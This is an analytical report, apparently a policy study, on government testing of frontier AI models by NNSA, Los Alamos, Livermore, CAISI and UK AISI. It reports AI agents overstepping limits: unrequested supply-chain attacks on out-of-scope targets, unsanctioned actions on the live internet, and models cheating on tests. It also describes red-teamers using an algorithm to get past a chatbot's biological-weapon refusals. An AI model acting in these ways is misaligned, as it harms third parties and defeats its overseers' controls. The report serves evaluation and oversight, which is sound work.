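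The test prompts also resembled the material used to build the classifier. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), Anthropic both trained and tested the classifier with prompts based on NNSA's indicators. A good score on such prompts doesn't show how the classifier would handle a user who disguises the purpose of a question or spreads it over several conversations. In a stronger test, NNSA specialists who hadn't worked on the indicators would try to get past the classifier, and Anthropic's engineers wouldn't see their prompts until the end.

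In the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "security theater." Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, argues that a model's abilities are limited by its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to prevent.

This is a good argument against the idea that Claude might leak a secret, but it is less convincing about other kinds of help. Without having seen anything classified, a model could gather scattered public information, explain it to someone without the right training, or find a mistake in the user's calculations. NNSA's red-teaming should have shown how much Claude can help in these ways. If it can't help much, Khlaaf is right and the classifier guards against a very small risk. The results are secret,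 so people outside the project can't check.

The 96% figure measures how well the classifier sorts conversations, not whether Claude knows anything useful about bombs.

### Los Alamos puts novices at the bench

The biology work at Los Alamos came much closer to directly measuring what AI adds to a person's abilities. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announced the study with OpenAI in July 2024. Earlier experiments had found that GPT-4 gave people a mild advantage in finding information that could help create a biological threat, but participants had only done written tasks, which don't show whether someone can carry out a procedure without ruining the sample.

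The new study would have people carry out and troubleshoot standard laboratory work with the help of GPT-4o, which could respond to speech and images. In an example from OpenAI (2024), a user shows the model an equipment setup through a camera and asks what is wrong. The possible tasks included putting foreign genetic material into an organism, growing cells, and separating them in a centrifuge, all harmless stand-ins for more dangerous work that needs similar skills. The researchers planned to measure how much GPT-4o improved people's accuracy and their chances of finishing the tasks.

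The early accounts differ on who would take part. The laboratory's announcement mentions experts, and OpenAI's mentions both experts and novices. Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024) describes a first experiment with people who might have no skill in molecular biology. The difference is important for a government worried about weapons, because tests on novices help show whether AI could enable more people to do dangerous work, while tests on experts help show whether it could speed up those who already can.

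A year later, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) described only the work with nonexperts. The nonexperts learned to engineer *E. coli* bacteria to produce insulin, and then to purify the insulin, with AI guiding them in a real laboratory. Los Alamos concluded that AI can help novices carry out complex biological experiments for good or bad purposes.

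The laboratory's short summary leaves out how many people took part, how many succeeded, and how a group without AI did, so readers cannot calculate the uplift from it. If seven out of ten people succeeded with AI and six out of ten with an ordinary search engine, for example, the AI would have made little difference.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the paper on the inconclusive 2025 pilot with ChatGPT o1, is probably a fuller account of the same project. If so, Los Alamos has shown that novices can finish a real procedure with AI guidance, but not that they do better than novices without it.

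Insulin is also an imperfect stand-in for a weapon. Making it in bacteria is a well-known procedure, and a model's training data probably includes many descriptions of it. A weapon-maker might need help with steps that few people have written about, and a model could be much worse at those. A laboratory can't ethically have novices practise the dangerous steps, so any study like this will leave some doubt about how far its results apply to weapons.

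Los Alamos was still well placed to do the study. It had laboratories, biologists, a group set up to assess the risks of AI, and a review board that approved the experiment on human subjects. OpenAI supplied the models and explained how they worked. Los Alamos funded the study through its Laboratory Directed Research and Development program, which pays for research the laboratory chooses itself, so it could go ahead without waiting for a federal customer. But it also had no customer to pay for a second round or insist on a larger sample or a newer model.

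GPT-4o was OpenAI's latest model when Los Alamos announced the study, but the short account of the results came out a year later. Officials deciding what to do about a new model would have had to guess how far the results still applied.

### Livermore's tools for the power grid

Livermore's two testbeds are for people who want to use AI in the energy sector, and they don't address weapons of mass destruction. The laboratory built both with DOE's Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER). Because CESER is part of DOE, which sponsors Livermore, the work didn't need the approvals required for an outside agency's order.

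The first testbed is Mjölnir, which CESER and Livermore launched in April 2026. The Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) lists electric utilities, grid operators, technology vendors and research institutions among the intended users. Users upload an AI model that helps plan or run the grid, then run simulated attacks on it.

Some of these attacks are meant to change how the model behaves. For example, a utility might use a model to predict how much electricity a city will need tomorrow. An attacker who made small changes to the weather data could push the forecast far enough off to cause a shortage. Other attacks are meant to extract private information from the model, such as customer records from its training data.

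Mjölnir then estimates how likely the model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely, how likely it is to expose sensitive data, and how it performs when something else fails. A utility choosing between two forecasting models can test both under the same attacks and see how much more robust one is than the other. But the user must upload the model, and a utility normally has no copy of a closed frontier model.

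The second testbed, Stormbreaker, followed in July 2026. It builds on Mjölnir to test large language models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, and AI agents, which use these models to carry out tasks with software tools. It runs them in simulated power systems and in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment.

The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) lists six factors that affect how an LLM or agentic AI system performs: the underlying model, its standing instructions, the user's prompts, any guidance on particular skills, the tools it can use, and the environment it works in. A traditional benchmark changes the model and keeps the other five fixed. If each factor had three options, there would be 729 combinations, and a traditional benchmark would cover three of them.

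Stormbreaker offers two ways to explore the rest. In "configuration transfer", the user changes one or more parts of the setup and measures the effect. A tester might give an agent the same task with and without a tool for scanning networks, to find out whether the tool or the model accounts for the agent's success. In "limit discovery", the tester makes a scenario harder and harder until the model fails. This still gives useful information about very capable models, which might all get full marks on a fixed set of questions.

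Operators can use Stormbreaker to see how well AI would help them defend a system or help someone else attack one. The second measure is close to what CAISSI needs to know about a frontier model's cyber abilities. Few AI teams have engineers who could build a realistic copy of a power company's control network, but CAISSI could presumably ask for access to Stormbreaker, since DOE invites interested organisations to get in touch. DOE's announcements describe how both testbeds work but don't yet give any test results.

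### When the government stopped using Claude

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (Associated Press, via PBS, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). The order arose from a dispute with the Pentagon that was unrelated to NNSA's tests. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude to fire weapons without human involvement or for mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. FedScoop reported that agencies already using the technology would have six months to phase it out. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, said it had removed Anthropic from its main list of approved suppliers.

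The order affected several DOE laboratories. Claude was available across Livermore, which has nearly 10,000 employees, and at Lawrence Berkeley, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). Idaho National Laboratory was trying it out for coding. People who use a model every day learn how it behaves and where it fails, so losing access to Claude probably also made the laboratories less able to test it.

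The laboratories' operators faced a second problem when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic a supply-chain risk and announced that no contractor doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with the company. This seemed to apply to the operators too, because the laboratories do a lot of work for the Defense Department. In early March, *Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz, 2026) described federally funded laboratories as unsure whether they could keep using Claude without putting their government work at risk.

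In *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, Salem (2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson as saying that DOE was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". The statement left open whether the review covered the red-teaming and whether the tests would continue during it. It remains unclear whether NNSA stopped testing Claude and, if so, whether it resumed.

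Later evidence on whether NNSA's tests continued is weak. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview whose summary of weapons risks covers chemical and biological weapons but not nuclear ones. The omission could mean that NNSA's tests had ended. But this was also Anthropic's first system card under the safety policy it rewrote in February, so a change of format could explain the omission equally well.

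Other parts of government still did classified work with Anthropic after the order. In June a US official told the Associated Press that the company and US intelligence agencies had used its Mythos model to look for weaknesses in classified computer systems, and that the model had found some within hours (NDTV, *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*). The agencies were using the model to test their own systems, so the exercise doesn't show that anyone was testing the model for nuclear risks.

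If NNSA did stop testing, the loss could be serious, because as of February Anthropic had no tests for nuclear risks of its own. Anthropic released the system card for Opus 4.6 before the order and the one for Mythos Preview, which it considers significantly more capable, after it. If NNSA stopped and Anthropic found no other specialists, its newer models would have gone without nuclear testing even though their greater capabilities made it more necessary.

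The classifier would be less affected at first, because Anthropic has the software and the list of indicators and can keep using both. But Anthropic would need NNSA to update the list if people found new ways to disguise their questions, or if better models made new kinds of help possible.

NNSA would also keep its specialists, who could use what they learned from Claude to test another company's models. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reports that in 2026 the agency authorised its first cloud for secret and restricted data, the classified information specific to its nuclear work. The cloud will support the Genesis Mission, DOE's program to speed up science with AI, and NNSA might be able to use it for model testing too. Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, said that the government could no longer take five to seven years to buy technology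 if it wanted to keep up with industry. Having the cloud ready would shorten the preparations for a new test, but NNSA would still need a developer willing to supply the model and an administration willing to let its staff use it.

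## The dedicated testing center in the United States

NNSA tested Claude under a partnership with one company, while CAISI seeks similar cooperation from the whole industry. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has made CAISI the companies' main government contact for testing commercial AI. CAISI has no legal power to demand a model, and it relies on other organizations for most of its weapons expertise. Despite these limits, it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Since then it has lost a director, published less, and come under closer White House control.

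### An office without a founding law

The Biden administration created CAISI, a unit of NIST, in 2023 without a statute, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick re-established it under a new name in June 2025. Transformer reported in July 2026 that its duties were still not written into law. Congress funds it, but a future secretary could probably rename it again or change its work without new legislation.

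NIST's list of the center's publications shows that, as the AI Safety Institute, the center drafted guidance to help developers find and reduce their models' risks and tested unreleased models jointly with UK AISI. It later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Khanna (2026), a letter to Lutnick from the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan then gave the center the added task of studying how far Chinese models follow the party's talking points and publishing the results "as appropriate". By October 2026 the center had its present name, which includes "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI.

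The center seems to be doing much of the same work under its new name. Two people familiar with it told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models, as it had under Biden.

Congress gives the center $10 million a year. Transformer reports that the center has about $15 million to spend in 2026, because it is also getting half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology upgrades at federal agencies. At $450,000 a person, the figure assumed earlier for laboratory staff, $10 million would pay for 22 people and leave nothing for computing or contractors. Civil servants probably cost less than that, but the center is still small. UK AISI has more than three times as many staff and, according to press estimates, from almost six to about eight times as much funding. The estimates may differ because some count the loan and others don't.

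### From agreement to result

The center signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, building on earlier partnerships that it had renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities. The new agreements cover joint research and tests both before and after release, and they allow testing in classified settings.

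Later that month the Commerce Department took down the part of its website describing the three new agreements and gave no reason, according to Transformer. The agreements may well still be in force, but outsiders now find it harder to learn what the companies promised.

Once an agreement is in place, the developer supplies the model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. If CAISI wants to know whether the model could help someone make a nerve agent, its engineers can get answers from the model, but they need a chemist to judge them. If the chemist's knowledge is classified, the work has to move to a classified system.

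CAISI finds such people through the TRAINS taskforce, which it set up in November 2024. The initial members included the Defense Department, DOE and ten of DOE's national laboratories. Those laboratories can therefore contribute to AI testing without the kind of order described earlier, although a large project would probably still need one.

The weakness of TRAINS is that its specialists work for someone else, and their own agencies' needs will probably come first.

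CAISSI shares its findings with the developer and other parts of government, neither of which has to act on them. Transformer points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none that CAISSI found. The companies may have fixed problems that CAISSI found without mentioning them, but for these models, all the public evidence of useful findings comes from UK AISI's work.

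Officials also don't seem to have relied on the center much. It was only peripherally involved when the administration delayed and then approved GPT-5.6. Before the government restricted Mythos and Fable, the center seems to have tested the model involved, and its director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But the decision still resulted from a contest among the president's advisers and business leaders.

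The total of more than 40 evaluations is hard to interpret because it includes work on models that companies had already released, and because NIST doesn't give the size of each evaluation. A two-day run of automated questions and a two-month study with weapons experts might each count as one. Counting from the first agreements, the center completed about two evaluations a month, which is enough practice to keep its engineers familiar with new models.

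### How it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

The center has published its methods most fully for Chinese open-weight models, which it can download without anyone's permission. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. The report, CAISI (2026), predates the center's latest name change.

The testers ran DeepSeek's model on rented cloud computers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. To check their setup, they repeated one of DeepSeek's own tests and got the same result. They then tested the model on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. They had committed to the benchmarks in advance, so they couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

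For tasks that took many steps, the testers ran each model in the same simple agent program, which let it use software tools. They also capped the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) that it could use on a task. Without a cap, a model could score higher just because the testers allowed it more attempts.

These are some of the scores, with two American models for comparison:

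| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Moving software to another programming language (PortBench, private) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified, public) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond, public) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
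| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025, public) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Combined score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

DeepSeek's hacking score is an estimate from only some of the challenges.

The combined score comes from item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. The testers estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, and gave the five subjects equal weight. The method lets them compare models on one scale even if some results are missing.

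On the scale in the table, a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a task. If DeepSeek V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 would have about a 75% chance and GPT-5.5 about 93%. The testers concluded that DeepSeek's model performed much like GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek had reported results level with those of American models only two months old.

The disagreement came largely from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's model nearly matched Opus 4.6 on the public software test but fell 16 points behind on the private one. The center could find this gap only because it had built the private test itself. The model may have seen public questions, or similar ones, during training. But the tests also cover different tasks, fixing a program and moving one to a new language, so the gap doesn't prove that the model had memorised answers.

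An official worried about cyberattacks shouldn't rely on the combined score, because it treats ability as one quantity. DeepSeek's model scored 97% on competition mathematics but 32% on the hacking challenges. A future model with the same combined score could be worse at mathematics and much better at breaking into computers.

The report also acknowledges that the center tends to get lower scores on SWE-Bench Verified than other evaluators do, probably because of differences in instructions, agent software and token limits. This is another example of the elicitation problem. The center's comparisons may still be fair, but it could underestimate how dangerous a model would be when used by someone more skilful.

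The testers also compared costs, because a cheap model spreads faster. They compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model they judged similar in both price and ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% less to 41% more. The calculation covered only tasks that both models solved, so it leaves out money spent on failed attempts.

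### What it buys, borrows and does for others

The center had the skills to write a private software test, but for chemistry it turned to Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests for government and business. The center and Scale announced a cooperative research agreement in February 2025, and the first product, a benchmark called DualChem, came out on 28 October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The leading models changed several times during those 20 months. The government chose the benchmark's subject, and Scale supplied experience in writing tests.

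DualChem has 600 questions on topics such as designing and making molecules. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Older benchmarks mostly contained openly harmful requests, which a model can easily learn to refuse. DualChem's questions are harder to judge because the same process might produce a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale keeps the questions private.

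Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the benchmark. They typically got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. Scale's researchers had expected the models to refuse questions that looked risky and offered little benefit, and to answer those with high benefit and low risk. The researchers found no such pattern. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use.

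The finding about refusals is probably more useful to officials than the scores, which mean little without a human baseline. Scale says it wanted to study how much a model helps a novice, but questions given only to models can't measure that. The questions can help officials choose which models to test in a slower trial with people.

The arrangement also leaves some of the know-how outside government. If CAISI wants a similar test for biology, the people with the most practice at making one may be at Scale, which says it could build more in any field the government cares about. The center has another research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit.

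CAISI also supplies expertise to other agencies. Smith (2026), in *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation*, describes the center's March 2026 agreement with the General Services Administration, which runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try out AI tools. The center will help write guidelines for testing a tool before an agency adopts it and provide ways to measure its performance afterwards. An agency that wants a chatbot to answer pension questions mostly needs to know whether it gets the rules right. This work is useful and gives other agencies a reason to support the center, but it takes time from a small staff that also has to test for weapons risks.

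NIST has a separate program with a confusingly similar purpose, the AI Technology Evaluation. It belongs to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, not to CAISI, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. NIST announced the program on 27 July 2026 (NIST, 2026). Researchers can submit a private dataset with a task to learn how leading models perform on it, and developers can submit a model to see how it compares with others. NIST keeps the data isolated.

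The first three tasks are to analyse images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. A hospital laboratory with unpublished genetic images might use the program to learn which model analyses them best. The program doesn't test whether a model is dangerous, but its sealed data serves the same purpose as CAISI's private questions.

### Two directors and an order to stop publishing

The White House removed Collin Burns in April 2026, four days after he became the center's director, reportedly in part because it was hostile to Anthropic, where he had worked. Many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned to do it at the companies that make them. If having worked at a company the White House dislikes rules people out, the center has fewer candidates for a post that already pays far less than the industry does.

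Chris Fall took over and left about three months later, in July. Khanna calls this a resignation in one part of the letter and says in another that the White House reportedly ousted Fall. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became the center's acting director while keeping his NIST post. The center still had no permanent head on 8 November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

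Between the two departures, the administration reportedly told the center to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models can do. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, cites several unnamed people familiar with the matter. A week earlier, Trump had signed an executive order directing the National Security Agency and others to build a classified process for testing AI's cyber abilities.

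Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter to two White House officials on 26 June (Budd, 2026). He supports the NSA's new role but asks them to let the center publish "to the extent possible". He argues that open findings help other researchers, and that the center's reports on DeepSeek warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

The center can reasonably keep some results secret. A detailed account of how an unreleased model broke into a computer could help attackers, and developers might share less if they expected the center to publish everything. But the DeepSeek V4 Pro report contains scores and methods, not instructions for an attack, and anyone could already download the model. Withholding such a report would keep little useful information from attackers and would leave businesses more dependent on DeepSeek's own claims.

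The center continued to publish about Chinese models for at least several weeks. On 17 July it released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. NIST reports that the model seemed harder to hijack or trick into breaking its rules than other Chinese open-weight models the center had tested. Anyone running it on their own computers could still get around its safeguards.

Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to let people download it by 27 July, and the two bodies published their assessment before the model could be downloaded. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it a way in. On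 a harder set of 41 tasks, leading American models achieved full exploits in 20, meaning that they could run code of their choice on the target, while Kimi K3 achieved none.

The halt was therefore narrower than the first reports suggested, or officials made exceptions. It may have applied mainly to American models, whose developers share them with the center before release. The Associated Press reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. That may be true of the center's own model assessments since the summer, but it issued joint guidance in October, the same month as DualChem, and draft guidance on uplift studies in November.

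The center's tests of Chinese models have also changed. CAISI's evaluation of earlier DeepSeek models in 2025 covered censorship as well as performance and security. Khanna complains that recent evaluations no longer report on propaganda and censorship, although the AI Action Plan called for such reporting. The DeepSeek V4 Pro report also omits the subject. It came out on 1 May, more than a month before news of the halt, so the topic was apparently dropped from published reports earlier, and perhaps for another reason. Khanna asked Lutnick to explain by 1 September.

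### Closer to the White House

In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. The officials would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center about six months earlier, around the time that Burns lost the job.

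The Associated Press describes a looser arrangement, in which the White House recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. The AP's sources were two former officials who wouldn't give their names, and The Information's sources were also anonymous. The center is still formally part of the Commerce Department, so it may now answer to both the department and the White House.

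Critics fear that the White House could change or soften findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would be in charge. For example, the center might find that a popular American model gave useful help with a biological weapon in the same week that the president praised the company that made it. An official who reported directly to the president's staff might hesitate to record the finding, and if the report stayed secret, nobody outside would know.

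There is no public evidence so far that anyone has altered a result. But the administration has removed a director and held back a report, both while the center reported to Commerce in the usual way. The center's place inside NIST gave it only weak protection, but moving its leaders would make interference easier, because fewer people would stand between the testers and officials with a political interest in the result.

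Supporters of the change can cite the center's own experience. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with Commerce showed why the center's leaders should be closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI. The Mythos episode supports this argument, since the center had tested the model but the people making the decision apparently paid little attention. If someone from the center had been in the room, they could at least have explained what the tests did and didn't show.

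Closeness might also bring more money. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more funding and support, but the center's regular allocation was still $10 million in November. A larger budget would help with the shortage of staff and computing, but it wouldn't protect unwelcome findings. For that, the center would need something like a legal duty to report to Congress or a director whom the White House couldn't easily dismiss.

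A center that depends on particular officials is also vulnerable when they leave. Cairncross lost his job in November, five weeks after Reuters named him as one of the center's two White House managers. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* cites a person familiar with the change, who said Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job. MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* reports that a White House official said on 23 November that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, would fill in until the Senate confirmed a successor.

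Clayton also chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created in October to coordinate the government's work on AI. The White House official listed offices that Clayton had worked with closely in that role, including the NSA, the Treasury and the Pentagon, but didn't mention CAISSI or the Commerce Department. The omission is weak evidence about the center's influence, and it isn't clear whether Clayton has taken over Cairncross's part in managing the center.

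The administration is asking companies to arrange some of the checking themselves. In September the leading developers signed a voluntary accord with Trump, and they have since promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. An independent committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027 to assess whether they are keeping to the accord, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026), a Czech news report on a White House meeting with the companies. As of November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor the accord. CAISSI would be an obvious choice to check the auditors' work if it had the staff and authority.

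## How Britain and other countries organise testing

Britain's testing body, UK AISI, has the money and staff that CAISI lacks, but no more legal power over AI developers. It therefore shows how much a dedicated testing body can do with resources and developers' goodwill. South Korea, Singapore, France, Canada and Japan have spent less and given the task to existing institutions.

### From taskforce to Cabinet Office

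UK AISI began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce. The government launched it as the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit that November, because it wanted technical expertise "in the heart of government", according to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), a trade association's copy of the government announcement. Ministers told Parliament that the new name better described the work the team had always done on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Other teams were responsible for freedom of speech and bias.

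The institute has never been a separate legal body. It was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the prime minister broke up the department. A government fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, announced that the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government.

UK AISI outlived its parent ministry, which is some evidence that it can survive political change. But the prime minister was able to move it without asking Parliament to change the law, because no law established it. The move also brought the testers closer to the head of government, as the White House has done with CAISI's leaders. The risk of political interference is similar in principle, though UK AISI kept publishing awkward findings about American models after the move.

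In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, the parliamentary committee's chair complains that a request for a meeting in July went unconfirmed until September (Byrne, 2026). The institute then offered a date when MPs would be away. This is minor compared with a ban on publishing, but a body without a statute has few fixed duties to explain itself to anyone outside government.

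### What the money buys

The AI Security Institute has £66 million in funding per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, according to its *About* page. It also has priority access to a public computing program worth over £1.5 billion. At about $1.33 to the pound, its annual funding is $88 million, nearly nine times CAISSI's regular budget. ABC News reports a similar, eightfold gap.

The budget comes to at most £660,000 for each technical employee. Even after paying for salaries, pensions and policy staff, that leaves a lot for computing, contractors and grants. CAISSI probably has little left after salaries, so the two bodies may differ more in what they can buy than in how many staff they have.

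The institute's funding has also been fairly predictable. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the government set aside £240 million for it in June 2025, enough for about three and a half years at the current rate. In October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million, without giving the period. If the institute spread the new money over three years, its yearly budget would rise to about £106 million.

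The same Budget funded several related bodies. One is a £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. Another, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*, is a £40 million National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents in which AI agents go out of control. These bodies could send specialists and real cases to UK AISI, but they could also compete with it to hire the same few people.

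The institute tested over 30 models between November 2023 and October 2025, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament. CAISSI's total is a count of evaluations, not models, so comparing the two numbers doesn't show which body did more.

Repeated testing can show how fast models improve. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of results and finds that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. By April 2026 the institute estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling about every four months. An official who hires a laboratory for one test gets a score for one model, which doesn't show how soon a much better model will arrive.

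The institute also tests safeguards. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of its experts trying to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. When the chatbot refused, they used an algorithm they had built for the purpose. The time such an attack takes is a useful measure of how strong the safeguards are. The AI Security Institute's trends report compares two models released six months apart. Experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general way around the first model's biological safeguards, and more than seven hours for the second's. Both sets of safeguards eventually failed, but the second would have stopped many more people.

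### The 32-step attack

UK AISI's best-known result comes from a simulated attack on a company's network, a test whose design stems from the institute's brief access to models. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, the institute often has only a short time before a model's release to learn as much as possible. It therefore committed early to automated tests. Most evaluations in 2023 put questions to a model and graded its answers, but UK AISI went straight to "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a small system and find a hidden piece of text. It commissioned its own challenges before adapting public ones.

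A capture-the-flag challenge usually tests one or two skills, but a real intruder has to explore the network, steal a password, use it to get into another machine, and keep going without losing track of what has already worked. To test this, the institute uses cyber ranges, which are practice networks for attackers. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers two of them. One involves a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from the first look around to a complete takeover, and the other a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

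UK AISI thanks SpecterOps, a security company that trains professionals, for designing and building the ranges used in this research (SpecterOps brochure, 2026). SpecterOps says it makes such environments to challenge experienced people, not automated tests. According to The Star, a skilled human needs about 20 hours for the 32-step attack.

Testers count the steps a model completes in each attempt and average the counts over several attempts. They also record any attempt that reaches the end. Counting steps shows progress long before a model can finish. With a limit of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (released in 2024) averaged 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) averaged 9.8.

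A model's score depends heavily on the limit on tokens. For the seven models in the study, each tenfold increase in tokens improved performance by about the same amount. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens raised performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A testing body with little money for computing would therefore report a lower score for the same model, and might call it safe when a richer attacker could get much better performance from it.

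In April 2026 UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done this before. It averaged 22 steps across the ten attempts.

Finishing such a long chain takes great reliability. Suppose a model has the same chance, *p*, of getting past each of the 32 steps, and one failure ends the attempt. Its chance of finishing is then *p*³². At 90% a step, it would finish about 3% of the time. To finish 30% of the time, it would need about 96% a step. Real attempts are messier, because a model can retry a step and some steps are much harder than others, but a small gain in reliability can still turn a model that rarely finishes into one that often does. For the same reason, a good average on short challenges can be a poor guide to the danger.

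A model that finishes 3 out of 10 attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, at 95% confidence. The result is strong evidence that Mythos Preview could complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to estimate precisely how often it would succeed.

The range was also easier than a well-run company's network. It had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI said it couldn't tell from this test whether Mythos Preview could get into well-defended systems. An official could fairly conclude that small, badly protected firms faced a new risk. Assessing the risk to banks and power companies would require a test on a range with active defenders.

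A finished attempt can also mislead if the model broke the rules to complete it. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) summarises UK AISI research suggesting that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more damage. Testers who look only at the step count would miss the cheating, so someone has to read the record of what the model did.

### GPT-6 Astra and targets outside the test

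UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. The institute gave the model cyber tasks in a complete simulation, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. Without being asked, the model carried out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) against targets outside the task in 29.2% of runs. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. The figures come from The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026).

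The result shows that the newer model, given similar tasks, went out of bounds over four times as often. The 32-step range couldn't have revealed that, because the testers had asked for the attack there. The result doesn't show how often the public version would go out of bounds, because OpenAI's filters are meant to stop some of this behaviour.

The timing was less impressive. The institute reported these results on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September. OpenAI may well have had them earlier, but another company deciding whether to let Astra work freely on its own code would have had to wait until then to see them.

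Simulations also have to stay isolated. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that, in the summer of 2026, agents under test took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The incident shows that a testing body needs secure facilities as well as good testers.

### What UK AISI still gets from others

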